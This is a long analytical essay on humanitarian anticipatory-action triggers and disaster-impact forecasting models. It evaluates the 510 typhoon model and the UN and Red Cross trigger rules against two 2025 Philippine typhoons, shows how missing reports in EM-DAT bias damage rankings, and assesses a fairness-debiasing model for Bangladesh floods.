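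The comparison was also uneven. The damage-curve model had nine more hours of forecasts and flagged more than twice as many places, which raises recall almost automatically. A lower threshold might have given the 510 model more hits too. In the master's thesis behind this work, *Evaluating the explainability and performance of an elementary versus a statistical impact-based*, Sedhain (2022) found that the simpler model did not improve when the forecast was replaced with the storm's observed track and winds, so the bad forecast can't be its only problem. The thesis and the later paper both conclude that a proper comparison needs many storms.

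### What releases the money

OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (3 October 2025) sets out the current UN plan. The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) commits up to $6 million in advance, and UN agencies, charities and the Red Cross add $4 million. The plan covers three of the country's 18 regions, all on the eastern seaboard: Bicol (Region V), Eastern Visayas (Region VIII) and Caraga (Region XIII). Three triggers can start it.

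| Trigger | Time before forecast landfall | Condition | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 3 to 7 days | Winds may exceed 177 km/h, on course for one of the three regions | 5.7 years |
| Activation | 72 hours or more | 510's predicted number of destroyed houses reaches the region's threshold | 3.4 years |
| Observational | 72 hours to landfall | Winds of 185 km/h or more according to PAGASA, the state weather bureau | 4.5 years |

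The readiness stage has a longer return period than the activation it is meant to prepare for. This is possible because one trigger measures wind and the other houses, and the plan allows activation without readiness. If that happens, agencies may have three days to do everything. The observational trigger is a fallback for storms that strengthen late. It doesn't release money by itself. The agencies have to meet and confirm it, and they should also consider whether damaging winds will cover at least half of a region.

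A return period of 3.4 years gives roughly an even chance that at least one storm will meet the activation trigger during the plan's two years. OCHA's *Philippines*, a summary of the 2021–22 pilot, counts about five potentially destructive cyclones a year in the whole country, so only about one in 17 meets the trigger. The trigger is deliberately strict, because a $6 million fund would soon run out if every typhoon could draw on it. But the plan does not help a family that loses its house in one of the other 16 storms, even if the family lives in a covered region.

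The Philippine Red Cross has its own triggers, and any one of three is enough. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024), published by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, lists them:

- Three days before landfall, the 510 model predicts that at least three municipalities in one province will have 10% of their houses damaged.
- The model gives at least a 50% chance of more than 200,000 destroyed houses nationwide, or 60% for 160,000, 70% for 90,000 or 80% for 50,000.
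- PAGASA forecasts, three days ahead, winds of 185 km/h in listed parts of Luzon or in Eastern Visayas, or 118 km/h in Caraga or Davao.

A trigger based on the number of houses destroyed, rather than the share, favors crowded regions over small provinces. An island province with 30,000 houses could lose all of them without reaching the national count of 50,000, while a typhoon that destroyed one house in twenty in a crowded region might reach it. The rule about three municipalities protects small provinces, provided the model predicts the damage in time.

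### Who the rules can reach

OCHA chose Bicol and Eastern Visayas for the pilot because the most destructive typhoons often hit them hardest, especially with wind and storm surge. It added Caraga after a review in 2022. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines 2024* (2024) planned to reach about 372,700 people if a storm hit the northern part of this area and 203,300 if it hit the southern part. It did not plan to reach anyone outside the area, however accurate the model was.

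The agencies have good reason to draw such a line. Three days is enough to deliver aid only if they have already registered families, stored supplies and signed contracts with banks and carpenters, and they can't afford to do that everywhere. But they based the line on past wind and surge damage, so it leaves out places where the main danger is flooding.

In 2024, six cyclones hit the Philippines in about five weeks, and the humanitarian plan that followed gave priority to nine provinces. Four were in Bicol, but the other five (Batanes, Cagayan, Isabela, Aurora and Batangas) were outside the covered regions. CERF reports that it moved about $7 million from anticipatory action to ordinary emergency response, and that the aid reached some 327,500 people. People outside the covered regions did get help, but only after the storms. UNICEF's cash payments, for example, began weeks later, in December.

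The Red Cross narrows the list further. It uses the forecast track to pick provinces, then chooses municipalities using six criteria: the 510 model's ranking, the strength of the local Red Cross branch, road access, reports from the ground, available volunteers and suppliers, and whether there is a checked list of recipients. The five criteria other than the model's ranking mostly favour places where the Red Cross has already been working, so even with a better model, a badly threatened municipality with no volunteers and no list will probably get nothing at this stage.

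### Two typhoons in one week

Typhoon Kalmaegi, which Filipinos call Tino, crossed the central Philippines on 4 November 2025. Typhoon Fung-wong, or Uwan, hit the northern island of Luzon five days later. The figures below come mainly from ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Kalmaegi* (2025) and *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025), which collect the official reports.

| | Kalmaegi | Fung-wong |
|---|---|---|
| First landfall | Southern Leyte (Region VIII) | Aurora (Region III) |
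| Sustained winds | up to 148 km/h | up to 185 km/h |
| People affected | 5.46 million | 7.90 million |
| Deaths | 253, unverified | 33 |
| Houses destroyed | 44,128 | 25,764 |
| People evacuated beforehand | 409,300 | about 1.5 million |
| CERF money released on a forecast | none reported | nearly $6 million |
| Households with Red Cross roof kits installed | none | 176 |

The United Nations gives a lower death toll of 213 for Kalmaegi, which is still more than six times the toll for Fung-wong. Fung-wong, the storm that triggered the early aid, was much less deadly and destroyed fewer houses, though it affected more people.

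These figures can't show that the aid kept the second toll low. The storms differed in wind, rain and landfall location, and the largest protective measure was the government's evacuation of 1.5 million people, which did not depend on the UN's trigger. For the same reasons, the figures can't support the argument Hanna Paulose of OCHA makes in the same UN interview, that deaths would have been "exponentially higher" without the actions that followed the trigger.

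The early count of destroyed houses was far too low. Officials had recorded 487 on 7 November, three days after Kalmaegi's landfall, about 20,500 by 11 November, and 44,128 by 26 November. An evaluator who tested the 510 model against the first count would have concluded that a forecast of 40,000 was far too high.

### Wind rule or damage model

Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people* reports that Kalmaegi did not meet the Red Cross's wind threshold and that most of its damage came from heavy rain, floods and landslides. Fung-wong did meet the threshold, and IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2025), the notice that started the operation, cites the wind rule and mentions no prediction from the 510 model. Any one of three triggers is enough to start an operation, so the lack of any action for Kalmaegi suggests that the model's forecasts had not reached their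 thresholds either, but neither source gives those forecasts.

OCHA and WFP give conflicting accounts of which trigger released the UN money. OCHA's update of 7 November, *Philippines* (2025), attributes the release on 6 November to the observational trigger, because PAGASA expected Fung-wong to peak at about 195 km/h, above the limit of 185. According to WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan*, the storm met the readiness trigger on 5 November and the activation trigger, which uses the 510 model, on 6 November.

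OCHA's version is more convincing than WFP's because OCHA manages the fund and gives the wind speed that crossed the threshold. WFP describes how the model works but reports no predicted number of houses. The house thresholds also apply only to the three covered regions, and the forecasts placed the storm north of them. Fung-wong may have met both the wind and house thresholds, since it was wide enough to threaten Bicol as well. Still, a wind rule probably triggered the release of the CERF money, and one certainly triggered the release of the Red Cross money.

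The name "observational trigger" is misleading here, because the agencies acted on a forecast. Fung-wong was still a tropical storm on 6 November and had winds of only 95 km/h the next morning, but the winds were forecast to double. The forecast was good, since the storm came ashore in Aurora, within the area PAGASA had named, with winds of about 185 km/h.

### Whether the plans covered the places hit

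Kalmaegi hit provinces inside and outside the area covered by the UN plan. OCHA listed Cebu, Dinagat Islands, Leyte and Surigao del Norte among the hardest-hit provinces. The last three are in Caraga or Eastern Visayas, so the plan could have helped people there if the storm had met a trigger. Cebu, which had 111 of the 153 deaths that officials had recorded by 7 November, is outside the plan's area and would not have been covered even with a perfect forecast.

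Fung-wong also made landfall outside the covered regions, but this time the agencies spent the money there anyway. OCHA's 11 November update, *Philippines* (2025), says the activation first targeted northern Luzon, where agencies had done little preparation. Before landfall, the UN's migration agency delivered modular tents in Cagayan, Aurora and Isabela, and its food and agriculture agency helped fishing cooperatives. Two days after the storm, five UN agencies were still preparing the main cash payments. Because so little had been prepared in the area, most of the aid planned for before the storm became ordinary relief after it.

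Catanduanes, an island province in Bicol that the UN plan covers, was among the worst-hit areas, according to Oxfam America's *Oxfam Pilipinas responds as Super Typhoon Uwan devastates communities*. Oxfam and its partners gave cash and food to 856 households there two days before landfall.

WFP managed to pay people in northern Luzon in time, using $3.1 million from the German government that was separate from the CERF money. It began on the day of activation and gave $73 to each family, reaching 210,000 people in total. It could pay this quickly because it used the bank accounts of 4Ps, a government programme for poor households. Families missing from the programme's list could not get the money, even if they lived right on the coast.

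The Philippine Red Cross aimed to strengthen the roofs of 224 houses in three provinces and finished 176 before the weather stopped the work. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2026) records that it asked for the money on 6 November and received it on 11 November, two days after landfall, because a weekend delayed the transfer. Staff had started work using the branches' own funds and materials bought on credit. At a later review, they considered triggering four or five days ahead instead of three, but decided against it because forecasts at that range are too uncertain.

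### Telling a bad forecast from a bad proxy

When a trigger fails, an evaluator can find out why by rerunning the same rule with the weather that actually occurred. If the rule now picks the right places, the forecast was at fault, and a better one could help. If it still misses them, the problem is in the rule's proxy, threshold or boundaries, and a better forecast won't fix it.

Most of what went wrong with Kalmaegi came from the rules for releasing aid rather than the forecasts. Its winds reached about 148 km/h, so even a perfect forecast would not have met the Red Cross threshold of 185 km/h for Eastern Visayas or either of the UN's wind thresholds. The Red Cross protocol has no wind threshold for Cebu. Perfect knowledge of the damage would not have met the nationwide house count either, because the storm destroyed 44,128 houses and the lowest nationwide threshold is 50,000. The rule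 about three municipalities and the UN's regional house thresholds might have worked, because a model that includes rainfall can at least respond to a wet storm.

In Caraga, the forecast or the lead time was probably to blame. The Red Cross threshold there is only 118 km/h, and Kalmaegi's winds were stronger than that when it hit Dinagat Islands. But the agencies need three days' notice. According to the AHA Centre's *Situational Report No. 2 for the Effects of Tropical Cyclone TINO (2025)* (2025), the storm entered Philippine waters as a tropical storm about 42 hours before landfall and became a typhoon only 16 hours before.

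Such storms are common. Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues report that of the 522 cyclones that made landfall in the Philippines between 1951 and 2020, 146 strengthened rapidly at some point, and most of these became typhoons. They warn that in such cases an impact model won't reach its threshold 72 hours ahead. This had already happened with Typhoon Goni in 2020. According to the peer review in Netherlands Red Cross 510's *Model Report* (2022), the 510 model did not predict an extreme event until a few hours before landfall.

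The forecast for Fung-wong was accurate and the wind rule released aid as intended, but the storm destroyed fewer houses than Kalmaegi, for which the rule had released nothing. The UN plan aims to protect homes and livelihoods and leaves saving lives largely to the government's evacuations, so defenders of the rule could fairly say that it was never meant to predict drownings like those in Cebu. But wind ranked the two storms in the wrong order even by the number of houses destroyed, which the plan does aim to reduce.

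The obvious fix is to account for rain, floods and landslides. The 510 model already uses rainfall, but it represents landslides only with a fixed map of steep and unstable ground. Free (2022), in *Improving the reliability of an impact-based forecasting model*, linked it to a separate landslide model driven by rainfall and tested the pair on two typhoons in Bicol. The linked models correctly flagged twice as many places and missed half as many. Two storms in one region, like Kammuri alone, are too few to show that this works reliably, but the result is consistent with what happened in 2025.

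A rain threshold alone would not have been enough, however. Six provinces had more than 200 millimetres of rain from Kalmaegi, according to Shelter Cluster's *2025 Philippines Compounding Shocks* (2025), but Cebu was in the band from 100 to 200 millimetres, along with more than a dozen provinces that had far fewer deaths. People died in Cebu because the water ran through crowded urban areas. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake had also hit the province weeks earlier, and a model using old census data on housing would not account for it.

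For storms that strengthen late, a different solution is to hold back some money for aid that takes hours to deliver. Agencies can't wait for a better forecast before strengthening roofs if the work takes carpenters three days. WFP has shown with its transfers that faster aid is possible where families are already on a payment list. A cash trigger set 24 hours before landfall could use a much better forecast of the storm's track. For Kalmaegi, that would have been after the storm entered Philippine waters. To help in Cebu, the trigger would also need to respond to floods.

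## How missing reports distort a ranking

When a wind rule fails because it ignores floods, as happened in Cebu, evaluators can see the failure because the flooded province reports its losses. A model trained on incomplete records can fail without anyone noticing, because it tends to miss places that report little, and the records evaluators would check it against have the same gaps.

### Need multiplied by reporting

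Suppose a storm leaves N people in a community in need, and each of them has a probability c of appearing in the records. On average,

recorded need = N × c,

where c is the community's reporting completeness. A village with 1,000 people in need and a working municipal office might report 900 of them. Another village, with 2,000 people in need, no phone signal and one exhausted clerk, might report only 600.

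Missing reports don't distort a ranking if every community's reports are equally incomplete. Records that captured a fifth of the need in every community would understate the disaster but, apart from chance errors, would still rank the communities correctly. The order goes wrong when differences in completeness outweigh differences in need. If one village has twice the need of its neighbour, but the neighbour reports three times as completely, the neighbour ranks higher.

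The same thing can happen with four communities of 10,000 people each.

| Community | People in need | Completeness | Recorded need | Rank by records | Rank by true need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 (40%) | 90% | 3,600 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 6,000 (60%) | 50% | 3,000 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3,000 (30%) | 95% | 2,850 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7,000 (70%) | 30% | 2,100 | 4 | 1 |

An agency that can help two communities and relies on the records will pick A and B, which together have 10,000 people in need, although B and D have 13,000. D is the worst hit of the four but ranks last in the records, below a community with less than half its need.

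Suppose an evaluator uses the same records to test two models. One picks A and B and scores 100% on both precision and recall. The other picks B and D, the correct pair, but scores 50% on both because the records count D as a false alarm and A as a miss. An agency that chooses the model with the higher score will choose the wrong one.

A model can learn completeness without any data on it, because an algorithm fitted to the records estimates N × c from whatever predictors it has. If villages far from a road report less, a model that includes distance to the nearest road may predict less damage in remote villages, even if their houses are weaker. Adding more storms averages out random counting errors, but it strengthens this false pattern if the same villages fail to report every time.

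The formula treats need and completeness as separate, but a storm that knocks down phone masts and floods the town hall reduces reporting where need is highest. Completeness also changes from day to day. Officials took weeks to count the houses that Typhoon Kalmaegi destroyed, so a ranking based on the early figures would have favoured the provinces that counted fastest.

### Gaps in the main disaster database

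A model that covers many countries needs records in a common format. It often gets them from EM-DAT, a database that the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, who maintain the database, describe its entry criteria in *EM-DAT* (2025). A disaster must have killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. The staff also require two separate sources.

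Disaster databases compile information that others have already published. The news agency Agence France-Presse supplied figures for 9,366 database entries between 2000 and 2023, three times as many as any other source. A flood that no journalist, insurer or aid agency wrote about will therefore probably be missing, however many people it hurt.

The figures are also less precise than they look. If a source mentions "thousands affected", the database staff enter 2,000, the lowest number that fits. If it counts families or houses, they convert the count to people using regional statistics. These rules are sensible for a global database, but a model trained on the data can't distinguish a careful count of 2,000 from a report of "thousands" entered as 2,000.

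EM-DAT's most serious limitation for ranking communities is that it gives its figures by country. It lists the provinces or districts that its sources mention, but doesn't divide the number of dead or affected people among them. DesInventar, a UN database built from government reports, has more local detail, but its coverage is patchy because governments contribute voluntarily.

Only about 20% of EM-DAT entries give the economic damage, and the gaps are not random. Delforge and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is often weaker in sub-Saharan Africa, and that countries with good loss records or heavy international media coverage are probably better represented. Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf (2022), in *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters*, examined disasters from 1990 to 2020 and found that the year, the type of disaster and the country's income group all helped to predict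 whether key figures were missing.

Analysts who keep only the complete entries work with an unrepresentative sample, but they have few alternatives. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, published in June 2026, uses only the reported values because there is no validated way to fill the gaps without bias.

Most of this evidence compares countries, so it is a good reason to distrust a ranking that compares Mozambique with Japan. It is weaker grounds for distrusting a ranking of two municipalities in the same province, where the completeness of reports may vary just as much but few researchers have measured it.

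### Aid that follows the news

News coverage influences where aid goes as well as what enters the records. Its effect on aid is hard to prove because large disasters attract both reporters and relief, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no influence on donors. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) covers about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and compares those that coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, with those that did not. The Olympics don't affect how much help an earthquake's victims need, so if relief falls during the Games, the likely reason is that the Games crowded the disaster out of the news.

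The US government was 5% less likely to send relief to a disaster during the Olympics than at other times, according to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a blog post on the study. A disaster that happened when competing news was heaviest needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one that happened when it was lightest.

The type of disaster mattered even more for coverage. The economics blog post *natural disasters and news media bias* (2017) quotes an estimate by Eisensee and Strömberg that a food shortage must kill 38,920 people to get as much coverage as a volcano that kills one person. That number comes from a regression and should not be taken literally, but the difference is too large for the method alone to explain.

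The relief data end in 2002 and cover one donor. More recent evidence suggests that news coverage, at least, is still skewed. Fetzer and Garg (2025) tracked 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries since 2016. International reporting rose most after earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less after floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

A ranking that matches both damage records and past aid is less well supported than it seems, because news coverage affects both sources. A community that reporters ignored may be missing from both.

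### A global model trained on these records

The first global version of the 510 model was trained on EM-DAT, so it inherits these gaps. *Global Sub-national Impact-based Forecasting for Tropical Cyclones Using Open Data* (Moss, Mejova and colleagues, April 2026) presents the model, which predicts the share of the population a cyclone will affect in each cell of an 11-kilometre grid. The team includes staff of 510 and of OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data. Like the Philippine version, the model works in two stages. A classifier predicts whether the storm will affect anyone in a cell, and a regressor then estimates the share affected. The model's 14 predictors include wind, rain, terrain, population and a count of recent disasters.

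EM-DAT lists 922 cyclone disasters in 72 countries from 2000 to 2022, counting a storm once for each country it hit. Moss and colleagues kept 780. They left out entries that had no information below the national level, affected fewer than 100 people or could not be matched to a storm track. This was unavoidable, because an entry that names no province can't be used to train a model about provinces. But it means they trained and tested the model on the better-documented part of a database that already leaves out many disasters.

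They then had to turn each report into labels for grid cells, so they spread the number of people affected in a province evenly over its population. If a storm affected 10% of a province's people, every inhabited cell gets a label of 10%, from the beach where the storm landed to hills that it barely touched. Where EM-DAT gives one figure for several provinces, they spread it across all of them.

Spreading a disaster's total across several provinces can hide a severe impact. Suppose a storm affects 200,000 of the million people in one province and nobody in the province next door, which also has a million people. If EM-DAT lists both provinces but gives only the total, each gets a label of 10%. Moss and colleagues call an impact severe when it affects more than 15% of a province's people, so the labels show two mild impacts instead of one severe impact, at 20%, and one unharmed province.

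*Global Sub-national Impact-based Forecasting for Tropical Cyclones Using Open Data* (2026) gives a label of zero to provinces that no report mentions. According to the paper's public discussion page, 25,185 of the 29,427 province-storm pairs (86%) have no reported impact, 3,624 have a low impact and 618 a severe one. An anonymous referee objected that an unreported impact should not automatically count as zero. Kyriaki Kalimeri, replying for the authors in September 2026, agreed, but the zeros will stay as a working assumption, under the name "no reported impact".

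The same referee pointed out that labels made by spreading provincial totals across grid cells can't validate predictions for single cells, and Kalimeri accepted this too. This leaves the model's detailed maps untested below the province level, so an agency should not use them to choose between villages.

Missing data also limited which predictors the model could use. Moss and colleagues left out river flooding because the index they considered excludes small river basins and lacks data for 22 of the 72 countries, particularly small islands. They left out a measure of human development because it lacked data for 19 countries. To keep these predictors, they would have had to drop the countries with missing data or guess their values. Leaving the predictors out treats all countries alike, but the model then has no direct information on river floods or poverty, even for countries with good data.

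### How it compares with a wind rule

Moss and colleagues compared the model with a simple rule that counts everyone as affected wherever winds exceed 33 metres per second (about 119 km/h). As in the earlier test on Philippine typhoons, they left out one storm at a time. They also tried two variants of the model, one without the count of past disasters and one fitted to whole provinces instead of grid cells. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

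| | Any impact: precision | Any impact: recall | Any impact: F1 | Severe impact: precision | Severe impact: recall | Severe impact: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 30% | 68% | 0.42 | 15% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Without past disasters | 29% | 70% | 0.41 | 20% | 44% | 0.28 |
| Fitted to provinces | 67% | 14% | 0.23 | 34% | 32% | 0.33 |
| Wind rule | 57% | 17% | 0.27 | 22% | 44% | 0.30 |

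The main model found four times as many affected provinces as the wind rule, but it also raised many more false alarms. The wind rule had the better F1 score for severe impacts, and Moss and colleagues recommend using the model to find affected areas and wind rules to judge severity. But the version of the model fitted to provinces did slightly better than the wind rule on severe impacts, and nobody has tested the two methods in combination.

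It is also unclear how much machine learning contributed. Bernard Alan Racoma, a referee, asked whether the model's advantage in wet storms came from the algorithm or from having rainfall data. Kalimeri conceded that a simple rainfall threshold might do as well.

Missing reports make the comparison harder still. The main model raised 2,101 alerts for severe impact, of which 309 were correct according to the records, a precision of 15%. The other 1,792 count as false alarms, but 1,238 of them were in provinces with no reported impact, and some of those may have been hit without anyone reporting it. If a tenth of these 1,238 alerts were in fact correct, the model's precision would be 21%. The wind rule's score would change too, by an unknown amount. The true share could equally be a hundredth, and EM-DAT doesn't contain the data needed to determine it.

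Results for severe impacts varied widely between oceans. The model found 72% of severely affected provinces in the South Pacific, 59% in the North Atlantic and 22% in the south-western Indian Ocean. It found none around Australia, where only one of the 15 entries included a severe impact. The model did best in the South Pacific, a region of small island states where reporting might be expected to be weak, which suggests that weak reporting doesn't always lead to poor scores. But with so few severe cases, these differences may be mostly chance.

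### What testing on later storms can reveal

Leaving out one storm at a time for testing means the model also trains on later storms. For example, a model tested on a 2005 cyclone is trained partly on data from 2015 storms, which no agency could have had in 2005. Moss and colleagues therefore also used walk-forward validation, which tests the model on each storm after training it only on earlier ones.

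Training only on past storms made little difference to detecting any impact, with recall of about 70% even when the model had only a few years of data. For severe impacts, the model trained on the past found fewer cases than the one trained on all years, and it caught up only around 2018, when it had 18 years of storms to learn from. The 50% recall in the table therefore overstates what an agency would have got for most of that period. The figures may also be optimistic because the team reused some of its tuning data in the tests, as Kalimeri acknowledged.

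Walk-forward validation does a good job of keeping a model from learning from future data, but it can't detect missing reports. Suppose a province is hit every year and never files a report. The model learns from the early years that nothing happens there and predicts no impact for the later years, and its predictions match the records every time. In the same way, the model would pass this test every year while Community D got no aid.

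### The count of past disasters

One of the 14 predictors depends directly on reporting. For each grid cell, it counts the cyclones in the previous five years whose reported impact area included that cell. Suppose four equally bad storms hit each of two islands with the same houses and population. If one island reported all four and the other reported one, the count is four for the first and one for the second. Some of the difference between real places will reflect real risk, since coasts that storms damage often also tend to have more reports, but nobody can tell from the count how much comes from risk and how much from reporting.

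Moss and colleagues warn that regions with a stronger reporting history will get higher predicted impacts, which "may reflect data coverage rather than physical risk", and that the model may understate risk where data are sparse. If agencies act on such predictions, the error could also grow. Aid to one island brings staff who document the next storm, which raises that island's count and attracts more aid, while the other island's count stays at one.

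However, the paper's own appendix complicates the warning. The paper uses SHAP, which divides each prediction among the predictors, to examine the count's effect. According to the appendix, a higher count lowers the classifier's predicted chance of an impact, but the main text describes the opposite. In the regressor, the count is one of the two strongest influences on predicted severity, but the direction of its effect varies from case to case.

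If the appendix is right, well-recorded places are less likely to get through the classifier, which is the opposite of the effect described in the warning. One possible explanation is that the classifier learns to associate high counts with no impact. About three-quarters of the data come from the western Pacific, where storms are frequent and each one typically leaves most provinces without a report, so a province can have a high count and still have a zero for most storms. This is a guess, and Kalimeri's reply to a referee who raised the contradiction lists several other possible explanations, including adaptation to frequent storms and differences in reporting. The data are not enough to tell which is correct. The authors plan to correct the inconsistency.

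Retraining the model without the count barely changed how well it detected whether there was any impact. For severe impacts, recall fell from 50% to 44%, but precision rose from 15% to 20%, so F1 still rose from 0.23 to 0.28. The retrained model would falsely flag roughly 1,100 provinces as severely affected instead of 1,792, but it would find about 270 of the 618 severe cases instead of 309.

An agency that has to pay for every alert would probably accept that trade, since it avoids about 700 false alarms and adds fewer than 40 misses. An agency that uses the model only to decide where to send a scout might prefer the version that misses fewer cases. The severe cases come from only 136 of the 780 entries, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference, so a few storms could reverse it.

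Removing the count hasn't been shown to make the model fairer either. The paper does not report which provinces moved up or whether they were the poorly recorded ones, and it scored both versions against the same incomplete records. In the four-community example, a model can raise its score by moving A up and D down. In a reply, Kalimeri accepts the point and presents the version without the count as an option where reporting bias is a concern, not as a proven remedy.

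Even so, the result makes it hard to defend including the count by default. Doing so carries a known risk to places with few reports and improves accuracy only slightly at best. An agency that wants to keep the count should have to show how much it improves the ranking.

### Testing whether a ranking follows the records

The easiest way to test whether a ranking depends on reporting is to retrain the model without a predictor that may reflect how much gets reported. An evaluator could remove the count of past disasters, the number of earlier aid projects, the number of news stories or the distance to the nearest government office. The evaluator could then list the communities that move up or down and check whether those that rise have few reports, which is more informative than the overall score.

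If removing a predictor changes the ranking a lot, the ranking relied on that predictor. Even if the ranking barely changes, it may still be unsound, because other predictors may carry the same information. Towns usually report more than remote villages, so a model can still learn from population and urban share how complete a community's reports are. Removing every predictor related to reporting would also remove much of the model's information about poverty and isolation, which affect need, and would leave the labels as incomplete as before.

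An evaluator can run a more demanding test by hiding some of the reports from places with good records. Community A, for example, reports 90% of its need. Hiding two-thirds of its reports lowers its completeness to 30%, the same as D's, and its recorded need from 3,600 to 1,200. A then drops from first place to last, although its residents need as much help as before.

To test a model this way, the evaluator hides the reports from A's past storms, recalculates any predictors that depend on them, retrains the model and compares its predictions with A's full records. If predicted need in A also falls by two-thirds, the model was mostly reproducing the local records. If it hardly falls, the model relied on wind, housing and patterns learned from similar places, and its predictions for places like D deserve more trust. Moss and colleagues report no such test, though the well-documented entries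 in their data would allow one.

This test is useful because the evaluator knows what is missing, but someone has to decide which reports to hide. Deleting them at random is easy, but real gaps may be worst where the damage is worst, so it makes sense to try several patterns, including one in which the hardest-hit municipalities send no reports. Places with good records may also differ from places with bad ones in ways that affect how well the model works. A model that works well when reports are removed from a prosperous port may still fail in a mountain district whose houses are unlike any in its training data.

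Without changing the training data, an evaluator can also compare the model's predictions for two groups of municipalities with similar hazard (wind and rain) and exposure (population and housing), one with many past reports and one with few. If the model consistently predicts more damage in the group with more reports, its predictions may reflect how much was reported in the past rather than how much damage to expect.

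Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, apply similar reasoning to officials instead of a model. They combined records from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency with hydrological models of floods, which don't depend on what officials chose to write down. They found that decisions shifted by 4 percentage points when a county's political alignment with the president changed by one standard deviation. They needed the independent flood models because a county with fewer favourable decisions might have had less flooding.

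A gap in predictions between matched places is a reason to suspect bias, but the well-recorded municipalities may simply have worse drainage, which would explain both their past reports and their higher predictions. Equal predictions don't prove that the model is fair, either. If the poorly recorded places have weaker houses than the data show, equal predictions would be too low for them. A model retrained to give both groups equal predictions would have the same fault.

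A quicker variant changes only one municipality's past-disaster count, say from zero to five. This shows directly whether the count raises or lowers the prediction, and repeating it across many provinces could help explain the contradiction between the main text and the appendix in Moss and colleagues' paper. However, the test measures only how the model behaves. Some of the combinations it creates, such as a sheltered inland town with five recent cyclone disasters, may not exist anywhere, and the model's predictions for them mean little.

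Comparing matched places and choosing which reports to hide both require a measure of how complete the reports are. A practical one is the share of strong storms over a province that led to any report. If typhoon-force winds crossed a province ten times in twenty years and EM-DAT lists it for only two of those storms, the other eight are worth checking. This measure is rough, since sturdy houses could explain some of the missing reports. To learn that D has 7,000 people in need rather than 2,100, someone has to go there and count, ideally as part of an audit sample that includes places the model ranked low.

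## Whether fairness corrections repair a biased ranking

Counting need in poorly recorded places takes time and money, so some researchers try to remove the bias inside the model instead. In *Toward Equitable Recovery*, Yesmin and Akter (2025) built such a model for the 2022 floods in Bangladesh, which affected about 7.2 million people. They argue that relief there tends to favour politically visible towns, and that a model trained on past data will continue the pattern. Their model ranks sub-districts, called upazilas, and its training is meant to remove the influence of the district each one belongs to.

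### Hiding the district from the model

A model can often infer a district's name from elevation, poverty and distance to rivers, so leaving the name out of the data is not enough to prevent bias. Yesmin and Akter therefore use adversarial debiasing, which trains one part of a model against another.

The model starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each sub-district's data into a new list of numbers. The data cover poverty, farming, housing quality, flood depth and duration, and the roads, wells and clinics damaged. From the encoder's numbers, one predictor estimates the economic damage, and a second predictor guesses which of 11 districts the place is in. Training adjusts both predictors to make fewer mistakes. It adjusts the encoder to help the damage predictor and hinder the district predictor, by minimising

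damage loss − λ × district loss.

The damage loss is the average squared error of the damage estimates. The district loss is large when the second predictor gives the right district a low probability, so subtracting it trains the encoder to remove clues to location. The number λ sets the weight of the district loss, and at zero the encoder is trained only to estimate damage. In practice, the software flips the sign of the second predictor's correction signal before it reaches the encoder. If this worked perfectly, the encoder's numbers would carry no information about the district, and average predicted damage would be the same in all 11 districts.

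Yesmin and Akter trained the model on 70 sub-districts and tested it on 17, with λ set to 1.

| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between districts' average predictions | $6.54 million | $3.82 million |
| Share of variation in damage explained (R²) | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Average error in the Haor wetlands | $3.50 million | $2.89 million |
| Average error elsewhere | $2.12 million | $2.89 million |

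The gap between districts fell by 41.6%, with a small loss of accuracy. Doubling λ narrowed the gap only slightly further, to $3.54 million, and lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount again.

The final ranking gives 60% of the weight to predicted damage and 40% to a vulnerability score based on poverty, farming, housing and flood extent. After debiasing, 12 of the 17 test areas changed rank, and one poor sub-district in the wetlands rose from 14th to 6th. These changes alone don't show that the new order is better, and the paper's validation only checks that the totals in its data match the official damage assessment.

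### Equal predictions and equal errors

Statistical parity, the aim of giving every district the same average prediction, makes sense only if the districts suffered equally. Suppose a flood does $12 million of damage to each sub-district in one district and $4 million in another. A perfect model fails the parity test because its average predictions for the two districts differ by $8 million. A model that predicts $8 million for every sub-district passes, although it can't rank them.

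In Bangladesh the damage was very uneven. Water covered 94% of Sunamganj, a wetland district that, by the paper's figures, suffered 39% of the damage ($159.6 million of $405.5 million). A good model should therefore predict a large gap between districts. The parity score is calculated only from predictions, so it improves whenever the predicted gap narrows, even if the predictions become less accurate.

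Equal error is a more reasonable aim, because a perfect model meets it with zero error everywhere. But the useless model in the example also meets it, since it is wrong by $4 million in both districts. It underestimates the badly hit district and overestimates the other. An average of absolute errors doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters most for a ranking.

Yesmin and Akter equalized errors between the two regions partly by making predictions worse outside the wetlands. The gap in error was initially $1.38 million. Better predictions in the wetlands closed $0.61 million of it, and worse predictions elsewhere closed the remaining $0.77 million. They call this an intentional redistribution. An agency could accept some loss of accuracy in lightly damaged areas to find the worst-hit ones, but larger errors elsewhere do not in themselves help the wetlands.

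It's also unclear how the correction helped the wetlands. Yesmin and Akter say that the ordinary model underestimated the most vulnerable wetland districts. If those districts were also the most damaged, raising their predictions should have widened the gap between districts, yet the gap shrank. That could happen only if predictions for the least damaged districts rose even more. The average signed error in each district would show whether they did, but the paper gives only absolute errors.

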